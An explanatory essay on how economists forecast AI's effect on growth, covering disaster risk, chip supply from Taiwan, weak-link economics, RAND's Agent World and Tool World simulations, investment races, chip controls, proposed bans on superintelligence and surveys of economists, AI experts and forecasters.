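Most forecasters publish the outcome they consider most likely, or one near the middle of the range. Rare disasters hardly affect such a forecast, because they are unlikely in any given year. But they do lower the average of possible outcomes, and growth rarely rises as much or as suddenly as it falls in a disaster.

Suppose an economy grows by 2 percent in every ordinary year and has a one-in-fifty chance each year of permanently losing 10 percent of its output. Over 25 years there is a 60 percent chance that no disaster occurs and output rises from 100 to 164, so a forecast of 164 will be exactly right more often than not. But the average outcome is only 156, because output ends up at least 10 percent lower in the other 40 percent of cases. Average growth is therefore about 1.8 percent a year, and the 0.2 percentage point reduction is as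 large as some official estimates of what AI will add to annual growth.

Robert Barro and José Ursúa searched national records since 1870 for disasters, defined as falls of at least 10 percent in output or consumption per person. In a typical country, the chance of a disaster beginning was about 3.5 percent a year, or roughly three per century, and the average fall was a little over 20 percent. If half of each fall were permanent, disasters would reduce average growth by nearly 0.4 percentage points a year. If economies always recovered completely, the effect on long-run growth would be close to zero, so the persistence of losses matters as much as their frequency. Many of the disasters happened during the world wars and the Great Depression, and nobody knows how likely similar events are.

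A forecast needs no separate deduction for disasters if its trend already includes them. The long American record includes both world wars and the Depression, and the 25-country record behind the lower of the National Academies' two forecasts also includes disasters. The risk of overestimating growth is greatest when a forecaster takes a trend from a calm period, adds a gain from AI, and treats the total as an average.

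The IMF acknowledged in its April *World Economic Outlook* (2026) that downside risks dominated even after the war had begun, which means that the average of the possible outcomes was worse than the published forecast. World growth has fallen below 2 percent, the IMF's rough definition of a global recession, only four times since 1980, or about once every eleven or twelve years.

Shocks can also make one another worse. In the severe April scenario, expensive oil and gas cut world growth by 0.6 percentage points in 2026, and higher expected inflation and tighter credit cut it by another 0.7. A fall in AI share prices, which the IMF modelled separately in 2025, would do more damage if it came while governments were already paying for an energy crisis. A forecaster who adds up the separate effects of these risks may therefore underestimate the worst outcomes.

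### An interruption of chips from Taiwan

AI depends on Taiwan much as the world depends on the Strait of Hormuz, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Demand is also concentrated, with the United States and China accounting for more than three quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment (Kurtenbach 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). A war, blockade or major earthquake could immediately stop deliveries from Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about 10 percent of world output in its first year, and a blockade about 5 percent. Those figures include much more than AI, since cars, phones and machinery also need Taiwanese chips.

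A loss of chip supply would be much harder to offset than the oil shock was. Oil from one country can replace oil from another, and governments keep large stocks of it. But a new chip factory takes years to build and equip, and companies have little reason to store chips that newer models will soon surpass.

At the rate of wear that Wachter and Wachter assume, an AI company that received no new equipment for a year would lose a quarter of its AI capital, at a time when most such companies had planned to expand. If AI had been adding 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, a two-year halt to those gains would leave output about 3 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Whether the loss lasted would depend on how quickly companies could catch up once deliveries resumed. Such an interruption would also remove the AI investment that supported growth during the oil shock, so it would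 hurt most in a year when the economy already had other problems.

### Why weak links make damage easier

Jones argues that weak links, which slow AI's benefits, may also make its dangers arrive sooner. Faster growth requires machines to take over nearly all the weak links, but an attacker can do serious harm by breaking just one. Jones gives the example of an AI that is superhuman at software engineering, which a malicious person could use to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such an AI could exist long before machines can do most other work.

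The formula that gives the gain from free tasks also gives the loss from damaged ones. If a task accounts for a share $s$ of costs and its output changes to $x$ times the original amount, total output changes by a factor of:

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y} = \left(1-s+s\,x^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

The table applies this to a task that accounts for 2 percent of costs, such as processing payments.

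| Elasticity of substitution ($\sigma$) | The task becomes unlimited | Its output halves | Its output falls by 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.9 percent | −3.3 percent | −51 percent |
| 0.5 | +2.0 percent | −2.0 percent | −15 percent |
| 0.8 | +8.4 percent | −1.5 percent | −6 percent |

At an elasticity of 0.3, the harm from losing most of the task is more than fifty times the gain from perfecting it. At 0.8, the gain is larger than the harm. The low elasticities that lead to modest forecasts of AI-driven growth therefore also imply a fragile economy, and anyone who cites weak links to dismiss explosive growth should take attacks on those links more seriously.

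The table exaggerates the harm from most real attacks because people find substitutes and repair what is broken. If payments failed for two weeks, shops could accept cash or give credit. Even without such workarounds, losing 15 percent of output for two weeks would reduce the year's output by only about 0.6 percent. To affect growth over decades, an attack would have to destroy something slow to rebuild, kill many people or set off a financial crisis. The IMF considered this last possibility in July, when it warned that AI could increase cyber risks to banks and payment systems and weaken confidence more broadly.

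Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Backup systems help too, because a task with a working backup is no longer a weak link. Jones shows that harm can arrive before the benefits, but how much harm to expect depends on how well defenders keep up with attackers.

### The Dallas Fed's chart of extreme outcomes

Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put ordinary and catastrophic outcomes on a single chart in June 2025. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* describes its four paths for US output per person up to 2050:

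- Without any effect from AI, output per person continues to grow at 1.9 percent a year, its average since 1870.
- In the scenario that Wynne and Derr consider reasonable, AI raises growth to about 2.1 percent for a decade. By 2050 this adds roughly $2,900 a year per person.
- In a benign singularity, machines improve themselves and output rises almost vertically.
- In a disastrous one, humanity becomes extinct and output falls to zero.

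Wynne and Derr attach no probabilities to the extreme paths and think there is little empirical evidence for giving them much weight. Their reasonable scenario is also cautious, with a boost of 0.3 percentage points a year, the bottom of a Goldman Sachs range that extends to 3.0. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank has pointed to an outcome missing from the chart, in which the AI bubble deflates and productivity hardly improves.

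Even small probabilities of the extreme paths would change expected output at least as much as the difference between the two ordinary paths does. An extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year for a decade makes output about 3 percent larger. A 3 percent chance of extinction before 2050 would cancel that gain in expected output, and a 1 percent chance that output becomes a hundred times larger would roughly double expected output.

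Average output is therefore a poor guide once a forecast includes such outcomes, because it depends almost entirely on probabilities that forecasters cannot estimate from growth records. It is also a poor measure of what is at stake, because a hundredfold rise in income would not make people a hundred times better off, and the loss from extinction would be far greater than the output that people would have produced.

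## How rival firms and governments change the forecast

Decisions about AI can move growth away from its forecast, as wars and banking crises can. Companies decide how much to spend on beating their rivals, and governments decide what AI may do and who may use the best chips. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, simulates one such decision, whether to allow autonomous AI agents. The simulated economy grows by an average of 5.8 percent a year from 2025 to 2045 if it allows them, and by 2.0 percent if it only lets AI assist people.

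### RAND's two economies

Sytsma calls the two economies Agent World and Tool World. Both start with the same output, population and technology, based on US data. In Tool World, AI makes human researchers more productive. In Agent World, AI agents also do research on their own and can replace people in any job. Output in Agent World is:

$$Y = K^{0.35}\,[A\,(L + \omega N)]^{0.65}$$

Here $K$ is capital, $A$ is technology, $L$ is the number of human workers, $N$ is the number of AI agents, and $\omega$ is how many people's work each agent does. In Tool World, $N$ is zero. If agents double the effective workforce, output immediately rises by 57 percent, and it rises further as the extra output pays for more capital and research.

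The number of agents depends on computing power. The economy spends part of its output on computing equipment, which becomes 15 percent cheaper each year, so a dollar buys about 26 times as much in 2045 as in 2025. Sometime between 2026 and 2030, agents become able to help create more agents, and their number starts to grow faster than the stock of equipment.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges.

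| Input | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Human workers that one agent can replace | 1 | 10 |
| Human researchers that one agent can replace | 1 | 20 |
| Agents per unit of computing power | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| Share of GDP spent on new computing equipment | 0.3 percent | 10 percent |

The number of agents per unit of computing power affects the growth gap most, and its range spans a factor of 1,000. Sytsma calls that range highly speculative, so the average gap of 3.8 percentage points is a summary of assumptions rather than a forecast.

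The model's structure also guarantees much of the gap. Tool World can grow only as fast as its human workers and their discoveries allow, whereas agents in Agent World can do everything people do, so no weak links slow them down. Tool World still grew faster in about 2 percent of runs, in which agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

### How 3.8 points a year becomes 3.6 times the output

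A gap of 3.8 percentage points in annual growth, compounded over 20 years, makes one economy about 2.1 times as large as the other. But Sytsma describes Agent World as "nearly four times larger" than Tool World by 2045, and elsewhere as three times or 3.6 times larger. These figures come from averaging GDP in 2045 rather than growth rates. Agent World's average GDP that year is 3.55 times Tool World's and 3.68 times that of an economy without AI.

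An average of final sizes gives much more weight to the fastest runs. Suppose one economy grows by 2 percent a year and another by 10 percent. An economy growing at their average rate of 6 percent would be 3.2 times its original size after 20 years. But the two economies end up at 1.5 and 6.7 times their original size, an average of 4.1.

The median growth rate in Agent World is 4.6 percent, so in a typical run the economy ends up about 65 percent larger than in Tool World. The 65 percent figure describes the simulation better than "nearly four times", which depends on a small number of runs with explosive growth.

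### If the safety problems are not solved

Agent World assumes that developers have solved AI's safety problems, so agents work reliably for people and cause no large-scale harm. It also leaves out mass unemployment and political opposition. Sytsma therefore treats the results as an upper bound on the economic benefits.

If the safety problems remain, a comparison based only on average GDP in 2045 would favour Agent World even with a 70 percent chance of losing everything. Sytsma instead values all output from 2025 to 2045, discounts later years by 8 percent a year, and allows for dislike of risk. On this basis, limiting AI to tools is worthwhile if the added safety is worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times 2025 GDP. The lower figure applies to the most cautious decision-maker, who gives little weight to the few runs with enormous growth.

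Sytsma considers this a low bar, because preventing human extinction would be worth far more. The bar rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP if the growth gap continues after 2045. Neither calculation includes the probability of a catastrophe, which is the main point of disagreement.

### Why rivals spend too much

Sytsma's model has a single economy with no competitors. In reality, a few companies are racing to build AI, and many of them expect only a few to win. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models this race as a contest in which the leading firms take most of the market.

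A simpler textbook contest, which is not the BIS model, shows why firms overspend. Suppose $n$ equal firms compete for a prize worth $V$, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A firm that spends $x$ while its rivals together spend $R$ can expect a profit of:

$$V\,\frac{x}{x+R} - x$$

The firm keeps spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when $VR/(x+R)^2 = 1$. Because the firms are equal, $R$ is $(n-1)x$, and total spending is $V(n-1)/n$. The table shows the result for a prize of 100.

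| Number of firms | Total spending | Expected profit per firm | Fall in the prize that wipes out all profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 50 percent |
| 5 | 80 | 4 | 20 percent |
| 10 | 90 | 1 | 10 percent |

Each firm ignores how its spending lowers its rivals' chances. Total spending on the same prize therefore rises with the number of competitors, and a smaller shortfall in the prize is enough to leave them with a loss.

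In this contest the extra spending is pure waste, but real data centres also produce something useful. The BIS paper therefore compares AI investment with the level that would be best for society. It estimates that investment is about 1.5 times that level under cautious assumptions, and about three times that level if demand responds less to price.

Racing also makes a bust more likely and more damaging. To get ahead, firms commit money before they know what AI will earn, and many borrow to do so. If revenue disappoints, indebted firms may have to sell specialised equipment when the other likely buyers are also short of money, so prices collapse. Chip makers and cloud companies also own stakes in AI developers that buy their products, so one firm's failure can spread to others. In the model, only a large productivity gain can sustain the boom.

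Overinvestment also makes spending weaker evidence of future productivity. Wachter and Wachter calculated that the five largest companies' spending would make sense if productivity in the AI sector rose to about 2.7 times its earlier level. If rivalry has raised that spending to 1.5 times what expected returns alone would justify, the same calculation gives 1.9 times, and if rivalry has tripled it, only 1.2 times. These figures are rough because the BIS paper measures the excess differently, but they show that spending driven by rivalry can make the expected productivity gain look much larger than it is.

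Firms might also respond to automation by investing less. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) describes another model, in which workers who lose their jobs to AI spend less, so companies expect a smaller market and eventually stop automating. In the model, growth first rises and then falls below its old trend of 2 percent a year. Most growth models rule out this slowdown by assuming that demand keeps up with supply. Whether it happens depends largely on how much profits from AI rely on spending by ordinary consumers, which is still unknown.

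Competition may also undermine the assumption that AI will be safe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. In the model, the more firms compete, the larger the share each puts into speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good, because losing would not protect them from a rival's dangerous system. A forecaster therefore cannot simply combine the fast investment of an intense race with RAND's assumption that developers have solved the safety problems.

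### Chip controls

The United States does not allow companies to sell its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in data centres elsewhere. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to prevent this. As Tang reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China and Russia must now identify their users. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

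In a growth model, the rule reduces the computing power available to Chinese companies. The effect on output depends on how much work AI already does, so it could be small today and grow much larger as AI does more. In RAND's production formula, halving a country's computing power halves its number of agents. If agents supply a tenth of all labour, output falls by about 3 percent. If they supply nine tenths, it falls by about 32 percent, not counting the effect of slower research.

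The Commerce Department did not estimate how much computing power the rule would affect, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). One indication comes from Moonshot, a Chinese AI company that usually releases a major model every six months. If it lost all access to overseas computing, it would expect a major model to take 12 months or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

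That delay would halve Moonshot's rate of progress if every release brought the same improvement, but a model that takes longer to develop may improve more. The effect on world growth would be smaller than the effect on China, because other customers could rent the data centres that Chinese companies had to leave. China might also respond by developing its own chips faster, which would make the effect fade over time.

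### Bills to pause or ban advanced AI

A bill introduced in September 2026 comes closer to the choice that RAND modelled. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, and would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

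The ban would roughly turn Agent World into Tool World, so RAND's 3.8 percentage points are one estimate of how much it would reduce annual growth. Someone who accepted that estimate and gave the ban a 5 percent chance of becoming law would lower their average growth forecast by about 0.2 points a year, twice what the CBO expects AI to add. But the estimate assumes the banned systems would be safe, and the bill's sponsors want the ban because they doubt this.

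A pause would delay the date when agents begin to multiply. Sytsma estimates that bringing this date forward by one year is worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP, with a range from 20 to 380 percent, so a one-year pause might cost about as much. The figure is probably too high, because Sytsma's method moves the whole economy forward by a year, including growth unrelated to AI. For an economy growing by 2 percent a year without AI, the same method gives about 20 percent of GDP, which would leave about 40 percent attributable to AI.

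The bill sets no fixed end date for the pause. Neither estimate accounts for what other countries would do. The sponsors want international agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere. If other countries refused, AI development might move abroad, and the United States could lose some of the growth while still facing the danger.

Governments can raise growth as well as slow it. For example, economists surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expect job retraining to add 0.2 points to annual growth if AI advances rapidly.

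### The case for adopting AI slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that slow adoption can be the best policy even when a new technology would make the economy grow faster. In their model, each sector can use either an old technology or a new one that might cause great harm. If it does, some sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back. For example, a school system might be unable to remove AI chatbots after learning that they harm education.

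A sector should adopt the new technology only when:

$$\text{extra output now} > \text{yearly chance of disaster} \times \text{chance of being stuck} \times \text{value lost if stuck}$$

In their numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, so the initial risk is 1 percent a year. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times what they produce.

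Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the new technology is dangerous. A 20 percent chance of danger falls to about 8 percent after 20 safe years and about 3 percent after 40. Waiting therefore provides information, and the riskiest sectors should wait longest to adopt the technology. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, adoption should take about 40 years to reach every sector. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent a year, it should take almost 60.

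Faster improvement delays full adoption for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay loses only a small share of the benefits when most of them lie far in the future. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future by 4 percent a year. With growth of 3.8 percent, the present value of the benefits shrinks by 0.2 percent a year, so missing the first year loses about 0.2 percent of the total. With growth of 2.6 percent, the loss is 1.4 percent.

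In the early years, however, the faster technology should be adopted sooner. The example assumes that the new technology starts out only as good as the old one, so at first there is nothing to gain from switching. The equations imply that the first sectors should adopt after about 9 years if the new technology is the faster one and 18 years if it is the slower one, because the faster technology soon becomes worth using in the safest sectors.

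Companies will adopt AI faster if other people bear part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the use of AI according to the risk in each sector, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer safety record. In a growth model, these policies would slow adoption, which is one of the inputs that differ most between Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that people learn about harm just as quickly without using the technology. If they discover problems mainly through use, they learn little from a long delay, and early trials in sectors that can easily switch back may be better. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this possibility. They also find that faster improvement in the technology should speed up adoption when the possible damage is smaller than the sector's output, and that preventing misuse directly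 could make faster adoption the best choice.

Their model also cannot handle very fast growth. With a discount rate of 4 percent, the value of the future becomes infinite if the technology improves by 4 percent a year or more, so the model cannot use RAND's average of 5.8 percent. The model also has a single decision-maker for the whole economy, so it leaves out rivalry between countries. A country that waited while its rivals went ahead would miss the early gains and could still suffer from harms that cross borders, such as cyberattacks.

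### When a new policy changes the old relationships

Forecasters often estimate a policy's effect from how people behaved in the past. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that such estimates can be wrong because people change their behaviour when the policy changes, an argument now known as the Lucas critique. For example, low unemployment had often coincided with high inflation, which suggested that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. But once workers and companies expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the benefit to employment fades.

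Chip controls raise the same problem. A ban on selling American chips to Chinese companies did limited damage to their work during the years when they could still rent those chips abroad. An estimate based on those years would understate the effect of a ban that also covered renting. It could also overstate the effect of future rules, because companies that expect tighter controls may stockpile chips or switch to Chinese suppliers in advance.

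A ban on advanced AI could affect investment before it became law. Companies might stop building data centres they would not be allowed to use fully, or they might hurry to finish their most advanced systems before the deadline. Past data on how investment responds to profits cannot show which reaction would be stronger, because companies have never faced such a ban.

The same difficulty can arise when technology changes, even if policy does not. Sytsma estimates the diminishing returns to research from data about human researchers, but acknowledges that advanced AI could change them. The simulation therefore allows the number that measures diminishing returns, normally 0.45, to rise or fall by as much as 0.03 as agents take over research. A change of 0.01 shifts the gap between the two worlds by nearly one percentage point a year near the middle of that range, and by up to three points near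 the ends. If AI changes research more than the simulation allows, the true gap could be far from 3.8 points.

Past data are still useful despite the critique, since many relationships hold after a change in policy. The critique matters most when the people affected can see the change coming and have a strong reason to adapt, as AI companies and their investors do.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

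A published forecast can also change behaviour. A prediction of rapid AI growth may raise share prices and pay for the data centres that make such growth possible, as in Caballero's account of investor confidence. RAND's estimate of the value of an earlier start could encourage governments to hurry. Sytsma warns that rushing might compromise the safety work that the favourable results depend on.

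Other forecasts help prevent what they predict. Warnings about superintelligence have led to a bill that would ban it. If such a law passed and worked, superintelligence would not arrive, but that would not show the warnings were wrong.

Sometimes no single published forecast can come true, even if the forecaster understands the economy and the government perfectly. Suppose a government will pause AI development if forecasters predict growth above 10 percent a year. Growth will be 3 percent with a pause and 15 percent without one. If forecasters predict 15 percent, the government pauses development and growth is 3 percent. If they predict 3 percent, the government doesn't intervene and growth is 15 percent.

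The forecaster could still publish two correct conditional forecasts, 15 percent growth without a pause and 3 percent with one. The CBO also publishes a conditional forecast, which assumes that tax and spending laws will generally stay the same. Anyone who wants a single expected growth rate must also estimate how likely each policy is, allowing for how governments will react to the forecasts.

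## What economists, AI staff and forecasters expect, and what they bet

In the survey for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues asked respondents for a single expected growth rate and for separate forecasts under different futures. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year from 2025 to 2029. The median forecast rose to only 3.3 percent on the assumption that AI would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030.

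### The survey and its three scenarios

The researchers collected answers between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 who work on AI policy), 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions), and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour.

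Only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed the survey. The economists who did were younger, less cited and more often European than the invited group as a whole. Reweighting the answers for experience and continent changed the results little. But people willing to spend a working day on AI forecasts may think differently about AI from those who are not, and reweighting cannot correct for that.

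Respondents gave a probability for each of three scenarios for 2030. The table gives examples from each and the economists' average answers.

| Scenario | Software | Physical work | Economists' probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6 percent |
| Moderate | AI does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Robots wash dishes as fast as people do | 47.4 percent |
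| Rapid | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers | Robots can help in any home or factory | 14.0 percent |

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person. They leave open how many firms use it.

### Growth forecasts with and without rapid progress

| Median forecast of total US growth, percent a year | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid scenario | 80 percent interval for the last figure |
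|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 2.3 to 9.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.5 to 7.1 |

The four groups agree closely about the next few years, and all expect slightly more growth than the CBO does. They differ more about 2050. In the rapid scenario, the AI experts forecast 5.3 percent growth and the economists forecast 3.5 percent. Even the AI experts' forecast is far below the double-digit rates that some AI company leaders predict, and the economists' is below the US average of about 4.1 percent from 1951 to 1973.

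In the rapid scenario, the typical economist sees a one-in-ten chance that growth around 2050 will be below 1 percent and a one-in-ten chance that it will be above 7 percent.

Economists most often cited slow adoption to explain why such capable AI would add so little to growth. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Others pointed to ageing populations, trade wars, falling immigration, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some thought unrest or a mass exit from work could reduce growth in the rapid scenario. The respondents with the highest forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles. A few of them doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure, since nobody knows whether it would include production in space.

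Several economists also noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Tamay Besiroglu, arguing for explosive growth in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, replied that poorer countries have often grown that fast while catching up with richer ones. Their record shows that an economy can reorganise quickly, but these countries could copy technologies and buy machines that already existed instead of having to invent them.

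The researchers also asked how six policies would affect growth up to 2030. The median economist expected a government programme spending 0.4 percent of GDP a year on AI to add 0.2 percentage points to growth, or 0.3 in the rapid scenario. The corresponding forecasts for retraining displaced workers were 0.1 and 0.2 points. The median forecast was zero for a universal basic income, a job guarantee, better unemployment insurance and a tax on AI's electricity use. More economists supported retraining (72 percent) than the AI programme (56 percent), although its median forecast effect on growth was smaller.

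### What the economists disagree about

Tom Cunningham collected published forecasts and concluded that people disagree much more about AI's future abilities than about economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the variance of the survey forecasts. Variance measures how spread out numbers are, as the average squared distance from their mean.

Each respondent gave a low, middle and high figure for growth, once overall and once for the rapid scenario. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set of three, then used the respondent's probability for the rapid scenario to work out a curve for the slow and moderate scenarios combined. Pooling all the economists' curves for 2025–2029 gives a standard deviation of 1.49 percentage points (a variance of about 2.23).

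Part of that variance exists because nobody knows which scenario will occur. If the rapid scenario has probability $p$ and raises average growth by $\Delta$ points, this part is:

$$p\,(1-p)\,\Delta^2$$

With $p$ at 0.14 and $\Delta$ at roughly one point, the result is about 0.12, or 5 percent of the total. The other 95 percent is variation in growth within scenarios. The researchers then split both parts into each forecaster's own uncertainty and differences between forecasters.

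| Share of total variance, economists, 2025–2029 | Forecasters' own uncertainty | Disagreement between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Which scenario occurs | 4.9 percent | 0.3 percent |
| Growth within a scenario | 78.7 percent | 16.1 percent |

Most of the variance comes from individual economists' own uncertainty. Disagreement among them accounts for 16.4 percent, and nearly all of it is about how a given level of AI would affect the economy rather than how fast AI will improve.

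This result contradicts Cunningham less than it seems to, because the formula multiplies the uncertainty about AI by the square of AI's expected effect on growth. These economists think rapid progress would add about one percentage point to growth, so even a large disagreement about its probability hardly changes their forecasts. If they expected it to add ten points, the same probabilities would produce a variance of 12, more than five times the variance from everything else combined. The method can therefore show why economists who expect modest effects disagree with each other, but not why they disagree with someone who expects growth of 30 percent.

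The scenarios are also broad, so two people who both assume rapid progress may imagine very different machines, and the calculation then counts their disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. The researchers think this had little effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work than in robotics. The researchers also limited the influence of growth forecasts above 10 percent. The survey displayed past growth prominently, which may have moved answers closer to past rates.

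The large share of personal uncertainty fits what economists say elsewhere. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'We are driving in the fog'* that in July 2026 more than 200 economists, along with 16 Nobel laureates, called for urgent work to understand AI's economic effects.

### AI progress since the survey

A separate panel of experts answered similar questions in February 2026. They gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities than the main survey's respondents did, but their economic forecasts were almost the same. This is consistent with both groups thinking that very capable AI would change growth only slightly.

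Progress since then makes the slow scenario look unlikely for mental work. At the pace METR has measured, AI would take about ten months to go from one-day software jobs to five-day ones. METR's tests require only a 50 percent success rate, so doing almost all such jobs reliably would take longer, but there are still several years until 2030.

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, resembles the research progress in the rapid scenario, where AI researchers compress years of work into months or days. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas cite it in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) as evidence that an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening. But the rapid scenario also requires robots that can work in any home or factory, and a mathematical proof is little evidence of when those will arrive.

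### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas share the AI companies' optimism about the technology but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. To show how large even that is, they recommend asking how rich a country will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. Doubling income in that time requires only 4.7 percent annual growth. Growth of 16.6 percent would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

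They accept that standard growth models can produce explosive growth, but argue that double-digit growth in the real economy requires five assumptions to all hold at once.

In some simulations, growth becomes very fast even if AI automates much less than the whole economy. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* reruns an automation model with a ceiling on the share of tasks that AI can ever do. With a ceiling of 40 percent, world growth peaks at 12 percent a year and stays in double digits for about five years. With a ceiling of 20 percent, it peaks at 6 percent. In the GATE model, growth can exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, according to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*.

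These results make it less necessary for automation to reach everything, but they make its speed more important. In the weak-link formula with an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by 43 percent if 30 percent of the economy becomes free to produce. That is enough for two years of growth at 20 percent, but spread over two decades it would be less than 2 percent a year. New capital and workers who change jobs would add to the gain.

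Moll and Imas doubt that people will keep spending heavily on what machines produce, because many jobs are messy, some physical inputs are scarce, and customers want a person to provide certain services. GDP growth is roughly an average of each sector's growth, weighted by its share of spending. If automated sectors grow by 30 percent a year and the rest by 2 percent, the automated sectors must receive about 29 percent of spending for total growth to reach 10 percent.

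The best reply is that automated industry might grow much faster than 30 percent a year. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses official tables of what US industries buy from one another to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, even without new technology. At that speed, automated industry would need only about 8 percent of spending to bring total growth to 10 percent a year. Damon Binder, who made the estimate, argues in Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier and that competition would make it difficult for any country to hold back. His calculation assumes that physical work is already automated, so it doesn't estimate when this growth would begin. It also doesn't show that buyers would want so many more goods.

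**Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.** Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) describes how this could fail in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*. Large-scale automation raises the share of output that goes to investment and may shrink the consumer market that rewards AI innovation. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle complains more broadly that most studies are about how much more people could produce with AI, and few are about what they would want the extra output for.

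When a country gains a million workers, it produces and buys more, and nobody expects a permanent shortage of customers. Moll and Imas would point out that AI systems do not spend wages, but the systems' owners receive the income and can consume or invest it. The objection about demand is strongest if owners save most of that income while firms see too few customers to justify expanding. Governments could then tax and redistribute some of it, so a lack of demand seems more likely to delay growth than to prevent it.

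**AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.** Attacks would have to cause a new permanent loss of about 2 percent of output every year to pull growth from 12 percent to below 10. A single severe attack would not do that unless it made firms afraid to use AI. This looks like the least demanding of the five assumptions, although the damage would be much greater if attackers had a lasting advantage.

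**AI could automate research and make technology improve explosively.** The main doubt is whether there will be enough computing power for experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that ten times more computing power would make the programme about five times faster. Central estimates of the returns to software research still suggest acceleration, but their ranges are wide.

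A better reply is that double-digit growth may not need this assumption. Binder's economy doubles every year with existing technology, and in Trammell and Korinek's model, machines that can do all productive work bring fast growth through reinvestment alone. Each added requirement makes an outcome look less probable. Five independent assumptions with a 60 percent chance each would all hold 8 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for four. The real assumptions are also not independent, since fast automation would make several of the others more likely.

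Moll and Imas's strongest point is about timing. Each reply shows that fast growth is possible once machines can do enough physical and mental work, but not that this will happen by 2040.

### Why years of argument have changed few minds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also helped run Karger and colleagues' survey, held a tournament designed to make participants learn from each other. It asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts for the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster initially gave 5 percent and the median AI expert 25 percent. Participants then read one another's arguments and earned rewards for explaining their reasons and predicting the other group's answers. Afterwards the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent, while the experts' was still 25 percent.

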